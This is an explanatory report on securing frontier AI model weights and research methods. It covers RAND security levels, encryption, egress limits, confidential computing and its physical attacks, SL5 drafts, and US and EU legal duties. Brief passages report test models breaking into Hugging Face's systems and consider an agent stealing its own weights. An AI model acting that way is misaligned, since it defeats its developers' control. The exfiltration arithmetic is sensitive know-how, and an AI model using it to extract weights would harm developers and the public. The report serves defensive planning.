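A thief may want the methods behind a model more than the model itself. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 20 experts, lists 44 attack routes and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement those for weights, and a company can choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

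Know-how is harder to guard than weights, mainly because it is small. Stealing a large model means moving terabytes of data, but a good idea can be explained in a few sentences. The experts pointed out that the attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Know-how is also stored in more places. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and its researchers' memories, and some of those researchers will leave for competitors.

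The four categories of conventional hacking accordingly shrank from 15 routes to 10, while the category for unusual access to data or networks, which includes surveillance, grew from three to nine. Six of the routes are new, including former employees, people who draw secrets out in conversation, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. A recorder like the one at OpenAI can pick up an executive explaining how the next model works, but not a weight file. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

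A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method. A rival that has these can apply the method to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole two years of such advances could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

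The defence is also more disruptive because it relies on dividing knowledge so that few people know everything, which hinders researchers who need to combine ideas. At the top levels, the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Most experts from the intelligence world considered strict physical protection essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted it was worthwhile.

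### The level that companies have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* had earlier put most of them at SL2 to SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 would take perhaps five more years of research. The two estimates suggest modest progress.

Outsiders can't easily check these estimates, because companies keep their security details secret for good reasons. The Mythos incident is weak evidence against the higher one. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders and hold suppliers to the developer's own standard, and a contractor's employee apparently gave outsiders access. But RAND's levels measure protection against copying weights, and a company could guard the weight files well while being careless about who uses the model.

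SL3 may be a reasonable target for now. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers it appropriate for current models, mainly because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. It adds that only SL5 would assure safety, but that even a careful company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone while less careful competitors press ahead. On that view, a determined state can probably steal the weights of today's leading models if it wants them enough.

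### Attackers with AI

RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024 by people, time and money, and AI has since changed what attackers can achieve with a given amount of each. Ament and colleagues had an AI model write Firefox exploits from published fixes for about $1,000 each. That is the entire budget of an OC1 attacker, and an OC2 attacker could afford ten. In 2024 the experts gave both classes a 20–40% chance of succeeding with known but not fully patched flaws, an estimate that now looks too low.

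AI will probably change the other routes less. It can write convincing fraudulent emails, as RAND noted in 2024, but someone still has to meet an employee to bribe them or get past the guard at a data centre. The gap between classes of attacker is therefore likely to shrink for hacking, while states keep most of their advantage in spying and physical operations.

The definition of SL3 refers to what an OC3 attacker can do, but its benchmark is a fixed list from 2024. As criminals get better tools, a company that still meets the whole list may no longer meet the definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that many developers, in their safety frameworks, anticipate AI that could give attackers an advantage over defenders. AI also helps defenders. For example, OpenAI used its own models to identify the hidden recorder and work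 out which employee had planted it.

An AI agent can also be the attacker. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. No gang or state was behind that intrusion, so it doesn't fit any of the five classes. Developers now let such agents write code and run experiments on their internal networks. An agent that misbehaved there would have an insider's access and a professional hacker's skills, and it might be able to reach model weights, possibly including its own.

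## Protecting weights in storage, in transit and in use

RAND's third security level, SL3, assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network, perhaps as an employee, an intruder with an employee's password or a misbehaving AI agent. The measures that can stop such an attacker depend on where the weights are. A developer can keep stored weights encrypted almost all the time, and can encrypt them again for transfer between sites. Weights in use are the hardest to protect because the chips that run the model need them unencrypted.

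### Encryption and the custody of keys

An encryption program combines a file with a secret key to produce bytes that look random to anyone without the key. RAND recommends 128-bit encryption for weights at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try, so attackers look for where the owner keeps the key.

A developer that encrypts 2 terabytes of model weights can protect them by guarding a 32-byte key. The key fits inside a small tamper-resistant device, but it is also short enough for a thief to copy onto a slip of paper. If the developer leaves an encrypted backup somewhere poorly guarded, only the secrecy of the key protects the weights.

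Large organisations usually encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a master key. The master key stays in a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses keys without revealing them. A server that needs the weights proves its identity to the module, which decrypts the first key for it. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but it does much less against an intruder who has taken over the server, because the intruder can request the key just as the server does.

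At SL3, the devices that hold keys can't share a machine with less secure programs or with other organisations. At SL5, RAND's list includes an "irrecoverable key policy", under which the developer has no alternative way to retrieve a lost key. This leaves no recovery process for an attacker to abuse, but the developer could lose a model if a device fails.

Two-person approval is stronger when it rests on cryptography. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, suggest splitting the knowledge of a key as one way to do this. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The simplest way to split a key *K* is to give one person a random string *A* of the same length and the other person

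*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Combining *A* and *B* in the same way gives back *K*, but each string alone reveals nothing about it. An administrator may be able to switch off an approval system that asks two people to click a button. Nobody can switch off the need for the second half of a key.

### Fewer copies, fewer people and narrower access

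Every extra copy of the weights gives an attacker another target. At SL2, RAND recommends that developers keep weights only on servers and search the network for copies that break the rules. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Training checkpoints are easy to overlook. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes each one as a portable copy of the model and recommends protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems.

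At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers can't make copies of their own. Each new full copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At least two people must also approve any change to security-relevant code, with no "force submit" option to get around them. RAND limits the number of people with each kind of access:

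| What people can do at SL3 | Maximum number |
| --- | --- |
| Run their own code on the weights, with capped output | 100 |
| Work with the weights directly on an isolated network | 50 |
| Make copies of the weights | 20 |

Experts consulted by RAND disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The right limit depends partly on what the access permits, since a hundred people who can only send prompts are probably less dangerous than five who can open the weight file.

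RAND therefore rules out direct reading of the weights at SL3, even by authorised staff, except in an isolated room. Designing a safe substitute takes care. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a program can call it a trillion times. Fine-tuning software that lets a researcher choose any loss function and returns the result is also unsafe, because an engineer can choose functions whose results reveal the weights bit by bit. RAND suggests three alternatives:

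- Researchers use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For example, one function could accept text and return the model's answer.
- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, which limits how much output they can take away.
- Researchers work without limits on machines with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

An isolated room is the most flexible option for research, but it is expensive and hard to scale. Its security also depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, and may weaken as recording devices get smaller.

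### Links between data centres

A developer can encrypt a finished model's weights before copying them to the data centres that serve customers. RAND's SL2 benchmark already forbids sending unencrypted weights over public channels. Developers make these copies rarely enough for people to approve each one.

Training across several data centres is much harder to protect than training at one. Developers do it when a single site can't supply enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together in near real time, according to Guo and Tomlinson. In a simple version, each site calculates how its own batch of text would change the weights, and the sites then average their results. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes, as much as the weights themselves.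 An eavesdropper who had stolen an old checkpoint and could read every later exchange could use the changes to keep it up to date.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept this traffic or place themselves between the two ends and relay it. An attacker who can alter the traffic could also corrupt the model, so these links need to protect the traffic's integrity as well as its confidentiality.

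Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers run traffic between SL5 sites through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. They don't consider this enough to protect the weights, so their draft also bars systems that hold weights at different sites from connecting to each other directly. Any transfer above the permitted rate has to go on encrypted physical media.

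Physical media can carry enough data. A courier who takes eight hours to deliver a 2-terabyte drive averages about 560 megabits per second. But the delay is the problem, because training software normally exchanges changes many times an hour. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about a form of training in which sites synchronise once a day. They concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules, and ask for evidence on whether two encryption devices would be enough to make long-distance links safe.

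Links inside a data centre also need protection, because they carry weights and intermediate results between chips. Thiergart and colleagues call for encryption in the hardware at each end of these links. Data leaving the building is easier to control than this internal traffic. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the data rates inside a data centre.

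### The arithmetic of egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave the system that holds the weights. It takes advantage of the size of the weights, which makes them hard to remove unnoticed, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.) The time a thief needs is

*t* = 8 · *S* · *f* / *r*

where *S* is the size of the weights in bytes, *f* is the fraction of those bytes that the thief needs, and *r* is the rate in bits per second. For a 2-terabyte model:

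| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit per second | At 32 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the weights (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 5.8 days | 185 days |
| A 4-bit version (500 gigabytes) | 1.1 hours | 35 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version (125 gigabytes) | 17 minutes | 8.7 hours | 12 days |

A developer that calculated its cap from the full 2 terabytes would badly overestimate how well the cap protects the weights. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only four bits of each weight, because models compressed this way still perform well. Many large models also consist of separate parts, called experts, of which only a few handle any given word, and a thief might get dangerous abilities from a quarter of such a model. To allow for shortcuts that nobody has found yet, RAND recommends treating the weights as at least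 ten times smaller than they are.

The cap must also leave room for the service's legitimate output. A model that produces a million tokens per second for its customers, at about 4 bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second, and any lower cap would cut customers off. An attacker who used all of that capacity could take the 4-bit version in 35 hours, but customers would notice that their answers had stopped. Using only 5% of it would extend the theft to about 29 days and make it much harder to spot.

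The developer can improve these odds by capping each machine separately. If 500 groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and share the work equally, each needs only 64 kilobits per second. A thief who controlled one group would need almost two years to take the 4-bit version, but one who controlled all 500 could take a different piece from each and still finish in 35 hours.

Another approach is to send out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or combining results and exporting only the totals. They also state that the whole method works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to produce. For most services, a 40-gigabyte model is not large enough. Even at 1 megabit per second, an attacker could send out a 4-bit version in 22 hours.

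The method suits research better than public services, because researchers can often manage with little output. In one RAND example, a server returns at most 400 kilobytes per hour, so taking even 125 gigabytes would require more than 35 years. A more generous RAND example allows each approved researcher 1 gigabyte per month, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need over ten years to take 125 gigabytes, but all 50 accounts together could take it in two and a half months. In a year they could take 600 gigabytes, or 30% of a 2-terabyte model, although RAND suggests elsewhere keeping total output below 1% of the model's size a year. A developer would therefore have to cap total output as well as the output of each account.

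An intruder who controls a machine can usually turn off a limit set in its software. RAND therefore calls for hardware limits at SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues do the same at SL5, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. The limit has to cover every route by which weights could leave. IAPS notes that these include management networks, which administrators use to control machines remotely. Each server has a small separate processor for this purpose, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that it works independently of the server's operating system. A strict limit on the main network achieves little if the management network has a fast connection to the outside.

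Experts consulted by RAND in 2024 disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views can be right for different systems. The arithmetic is much more favourable to limits for a large model used by a few researchers than for a small model with millions of customers.

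In May 2025, Anthropic adopted egress limits, two-party authorisation and control over the software on employees' devices, which together were meant to protect its weights from non-state attackers. Anthropic said that its systems could block suspicious traffic, and that it expected to lower the egress limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

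### How confidential computing works

Computing on encrypted numbers is possible but far too slow for large models, so a chip has to decrypt the weights before using them. On an ordinary server, the operating system can then read the decrypted weights, as can an intruder who controls the operating system or an administrator at the cloud company that owns the machine.

Confidential computing is a way to keep these people out. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine cannot read. For a language model, the protected area has to include the AI chips as well as the main processor. A typical session goes like this:

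1. **Isolation.** The hardware reserves memory for the protected area and refuses requests from the operating system to read it.
2. **Measurement.** As the protected area starts up, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. Any change to the software changes the hashes.
3. **Remote attestation.** The developer's key server sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs this number and the hashes with a secret key that comes from its manufacturer. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report.
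4. **Key release.** The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only this protected area can open.
5. **Use.** The protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts any data before passing them to the rest of the machine.

A cloud company could then run a closed model without being able to read it. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND did not yet consider the technology ready for production.

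The method assumes that the approved software doesn't leak, but Thiergart and colleagues describe a way it could. A hostile operating system can't run its own software in the protected area, but it may be able to choose the order in which approved operations run. A particular sequence could copy the weights out even if each operation is harmless alone. One remedy is for the chip to accept only approved sequences. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones that engineers can check thoroughly, which is more work for the developer but doesn't depend on the chip maker.

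Thiergart and colleagues also want the AI chip to protect itself. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor. An attacker who breaks that environment may therefore reach the weights without attacking the AI chip directly. The isolation can also fail if nobody clears a chip's memory after a job. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next customer may then be able to read what remains.

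### Slowdown and physical attacks

How much confidential computing slows a model depends on how much data the chips exchange. Researchers at the company Phala found in 2024 that protection slowed most language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%, and hardly slowed large models at all. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the AI chip, while the calculation ran at nearly full speed. Training involves far more exchanges. In 2025 a team at the University of Southern California trained models on four protected chips and found that each step took eight times as long on average. That test used small models and hardware without fast encrypted links between chips, so it is weak evidence about newer systems, but it helps explain why confidential computing has been more practical for serving models than for training them.

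Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In October 2025 academic researchers published one called TEE.fail. They spent less than $1,000 on a device that sits between a server's memory modules and its circuit board and records the encrypted data. Because the processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, the researchers could use repeated patterns to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their attestation reports. On AMD machines they recovered keys from software running inside the protected area, but not the processor's own signing key.

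Someone with a stolen Intel signing key can forge a report that makes a key server accept an unprotected machine as a protected one and send it the key for the weights. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection, which relies on the main processor's report. A few weeks earlier, another team had broken into protected memory on older servers with a device that cost about $50.

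Both attacks require physical access to a server, and chip makers say their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore remains useful against hackers who work over the network, but does not replace guards and locked doors. A developer that rents machines still has to trust the cloud company's staff not to open them, even though a major reason to use confidential computing is to keep that company from accessing the weights. The developer can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to particular machines in buildings it has inspected.

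Attackers might also learn secrets without touching the server, by measuring its power use or radio emissions. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Independent researchers find it hard to check its defenses because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

### Four documents that turn levels into controls

RAND's benchmarks list what a secure developer should have, but are too general for an engineer to build from or an assessor to check. Four newer efforts are more specific:

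| Document | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Protection against criminal gangs and insiders, judging by its title | RAND presented it at a NIST event in July 2026 |
| SL5 Task Force's overlay | Measures for SL5 that take years to prepare | Preliminary draft, version 0.1, March 2026 |
| RAND's secure inference data centres | Buildings that run finished models at SL5 | Published design strategy, August 2026 |
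| NIST's SP 800-239 | Threats to the computing systems in AI data centres | First public draft, July 2026; comments closed on 25 September |

The SL3 standard would probably be the most useful to companies now, since outside estimates put the leading companies at about SL2 to SL3. However, its text does not seem to be public. NIST (2026) lists a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" by Jair Aguirre in the programme for its July event. Until the standard is published, developers have only the 2024 benchmark.

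The SL5 draft is the most detailed of the four. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so organisations that already use that catalogue can see what they would have to add. They divide an SL5 developer's systems into a research network with no connection to the outside world and, inside it, smaller "weight enclaves". The enclaves hold the weights and run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave stays within a single building.

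The buildings meet the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, nobody may bring in a wireless device, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

An isolated network can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because their design is for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more inside the company than on sale. The model works in the enclave and sends out plans for experiments, which less capable models can carry out elsewhere on the isolated network. The draft does not yet include measures specifically against a model that tries to steal its own weights, though they expect the defences against spies to help.

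This first version covers only measures with long lead times, and Thiergart and colleagues leave several values undecided, including the bandwidth cap. They would let the developer's own head of security certify its buildings, but ask whether that gives any real assurance.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of running a finished model for users without exposing its weights. The design divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. An incoming diode can deliver questions, but an intruder cannot receive a reply through it. The system must still send answers out, so a limit on outgoing data remains important. For the most critical components, RAND recommends formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

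These buildings would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects, not for general use. A developer couldn't train a model in one, so it would need other protection for the copy it trained elsewhere.

In the draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson analyse threats and give basic recommendations, such as logging every query and requiring a person to approve critical actions. They explain confidential computing only briefly and mention limits on outgoing data as an option for high-security sites. The draft covers the systems that store data, run models, give users access and manage machines, but not the building, its power and cooling, its suppliers or its staff, which NIST plans to cover separately. It is intended as groundwork for later guidelines, so a company can't claim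 to have reached a security level by following it.

Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used general standards and found that many of their controls are still essential, but that they don't define checkpoints or training runs as assets to protect. It recommends starting from NIST's strictest set of general controls and adding an overlay for AI, which is close to what the SL5 Task Force has done.

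### What strong protection costs researchers

AI researchers often work by trying something, looking inside the model and trying again within minutes. Some of the strongest protections slow this work. RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings don't meet its conditions for SL3, because they need full access to the weights. A developer would have to rebuild these tools, move them to an isolated room or do without them. This also affects safety research, since people who study a model's internal workings need that access most.

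Security reviews add further delay. At SL3, security staff must review every sensitive action before anyone carries it out. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive programming in the enclaves, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. They allow faster experiments on the rest of the isolated network. Researchers could test many ideas there on less sensitive models, but would have to wait to test ideas on the most capable one.

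The restrictions also affect people's lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about protecting research methods from capable states, mention intensive vetting and limits on remote work and communication. Some researchers would probably leave for a less restrictive competitor and take their knowledge with them. The experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed most about measures of this kind, both how much they would help and how much they would cost.

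### Whether SL5 is feasible by 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so, though it doesn't expect them to adopt its standard immediately. The project's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a target of three to six months for putting SL5 into effect. It also predicts that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

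Hardware is the most obvious obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues say that security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that customers who want them have to influence a chip while its maker is still planning it. Manufacturers are probably already designing the chips that data centres will install in 2028. If those chips lack the necessary protections, developers will have to rely more on isolated buildings and strict control of software.

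Vetting staff is another difficulty. A private company can't investigate job candidates as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a determined state. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new laws. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, buildings and vetting, so that the government and companies would at least have the option of using them.

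RAND is more optimistic about its proposed inference data centres, which it says companies can build today with proven technologies. In 2024 it considered SL5 not yet possible. Both judgements can be correct, because running a fixed model for a few approved users is much easier than protecting a whole research company. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim still needs testing on a real building.

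Sceptics doubt that these measures would work and that companies would adopt them. IAPS notes that foreign states often break into even high-security government systems, which have had such protections for decades. Even if the measures worked, companies might refuse them, because isolation and strict rules for suppliers would slow a company down while its competitors carried on as before.

On this evidence, a few isolated sites that run finished models at something close to SL5 by 2028 seem achievable if construction starts soon. Training the most capable models at that level by 2029 looks much less likely, especially across several sites. Waiting is also risky, even if a company can meet the six-month target, because adopting SL5 can't recover weights that someone has already copied. The company would have to decide at least six months before it trains the model it most wants to protect.

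## Who is obliged to protect weights, and who checks

A developer that never gets past SL2 doesn't break any American law by that alone. No federal or state rule sets a minimum level of protection for the weights of a commercial model. Developers instead face pressures that range from large fines in Europe to promises they have made about themselves. In rough order of force:

| Pressure | What it requires for weights | Cost of falling short | Who checks |
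| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Adequate security for the most capable models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| State laws | A published plan that the developer must follow | Up to $1 million per violation in California | State officials, and outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Defense contracts | Standards that the Pentagon has yet to write | Probably the contract | Undecided |
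| Civilian federal contracts | Whatever each agency chooses to require | The sale | Each agency |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing that the White House has made public | No formal penalty | Unknown |
| Company promises | Whatever the company chose | Embarrassment | Mostly the company |

### Europe's duty of adequate protection

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call the American approach "comparatively light-touch" beside the EU's binding AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

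"Adequate" is vague, so the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that companies can sign to show how they comply. A company that signs must state which attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. These are close to the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The company must include state hackers only if it expects them, though it must consider how capable its models are and will become.

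The code lists measures much like RAND's, including an inventory of every place that holds unreleased weights, encryption, strict limits on access and background checks on staff. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. It must also report a serious breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since stealing it would add little danger.

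Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the measures for protecting weights. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show what it will accept as adequate. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

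### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

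That wording covers both integrity and confidentiality, and it covers insiders. But it sets no standard, so a developer could comply by describing weak protections and carrying them out. The law also lets developers redact what they publish to protect their security, which is sensible but gives the public little basis for judging the protections.

The incident-reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model and used it without causing either, the developer would not have to report the theft under that rule.

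New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach, with the same revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois was the first state to require this. If the auditors compare a developer's conduct with its published plan, their findings on weights will be less useful when the plan is vague about how weights are protected.

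### The Pentagon's unfinished framework

Congress came closest to a real American standard in the defense authorization act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then change procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems, and explicitly covers model weights.

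Security must be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the system. The strictest tier, for the most capable models, must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and military command. This is far more demanding than California's law. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, which could justify a weaker rule.

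A developer without defense contracts falls outside the framework, however dangerous its models are. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, but left out Anthropic after a dispute about military uses of its Claude models.

The law sets no deadline for the framework. It required the Secretary only to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, according to *CMMC for AI?* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. After that date, *AI Framework for CMMC*, by the consultancy Elevate, still described the framework as under development. This is weak evidence because Elevate sells compliance services, but no finished framework seems to be public.

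Congress wanted the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its program for checking how contractors protect sensitive government information. That program is now in doubt. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) explains that Phase II would have required many contractors to be assessed by an outside organisation from 10 November 2026. The department suspended that phase on 13 July. Its aims included faster procurement and lower barriers for small businesses. In September, it was still reviewing contractors' comments, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

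For now, contractors with the more sensitive kind of information assess themselves against 110 requirements and affirm every year that they comply. Elevate notes that an inaccurate self-assessment can expose a company to legal action under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. But these rules protect information that the government possesses or that someone creates on its behalf, so they would not usually cover the weights of a model that a company trained for the general market.

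CMMC began with a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, and its first phase started in November 2025. If section 1513 takes as long to implement, its requirements will reach contracts in late 2031.

Some senators want earlier warning of theft. In October 2026, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for contractors with AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, those companies would have to disclose who has access to their weights, certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate, and report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. Another Senate bill, S. 4656, published by GovInfo, also treats theft of weights as an incident, without California's condition that someone has died or been hurt.

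The 2026 defense act also directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Guidance doesn't bind private companies by itself, but it can become binding later. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, gives the example of NIST's SP 800-53, which became compulsory for many federal contractors. Wiley expects that the draft SP 800-239 on AI data centres may become compulsory in the same way.

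### Supplier declarations to civilian agencies

Civilian agencies relied mainly on a supplier declaration that the White House budget office introduced in 2022. CISA wrote a standard version, the Common Form, which Inside Government Contracts describes in *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). A senior person at the supplier declared that the company followed selected SSDF practices, such as separating its build environments, tracking the origin of components and checking for vulnerabilities. Suppliers usually assessed themselves, so the main check was the legal risk of signing a false statement.

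CISA released its secure software attestation form in March 2024, four months before NIST finished its profile for AI. The form didn't mention model weights, so an AI company could sign it truthfully without revealing how many employees could copy its best model.

In his memorandum of 23 January 2026, Vought rescinded the 2022 requirement and a companion policy. Agencies may still use the form, and their contracts may require a bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, this bill should describe the system as it runs. Agencies must also keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their own risks. Different agencies can therefore require different evidence from the same AI company, and some can require very little.

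Vought objected that the old policy kept agencies from tailoring their requirements and ignored insecure hardware. His point about hardware is fair, particularly for AI, where a flaw in a chip can defeat the encryption that protects the weights. But his memorandum lists hardware guidance only as an option for agencies.

Even the old mandate gave agencies little reason to examine protection against theft. An agency that buys access to a closed model suffers directly if someone alters the model, but its service works as before if someone copies the weights.

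### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only for its biological capabilities would therefore not be covered.

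Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. These requirements most naturally protect a developer from a leak on the government's side, and they set no standard for the developer's own servers. The order also doesn't specify whether access means a copy of the weights or only an account, which could let the weights stay where they were.

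The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it includes conditions on how developers protect their weights.

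The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models, but companies may still find it hard to stay out. Levi and colleagues expect that those that do could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives companies a reason to cooperate with the government, but not necessarily to spend more on protecting weights.

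NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, is more relevant to theft. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests this could include joint testing and technical support, which companies would need in order to reach the highest security levels.

### What companies have promised

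In July 2023, leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would invest in safeguards for proprietary and unreleased weights, including safeguards against insiders (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). When researchers later scored companies on how far their practices matched their commitments, the average for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have scored low because they keep their security practices secret, rather than because they neglect security.

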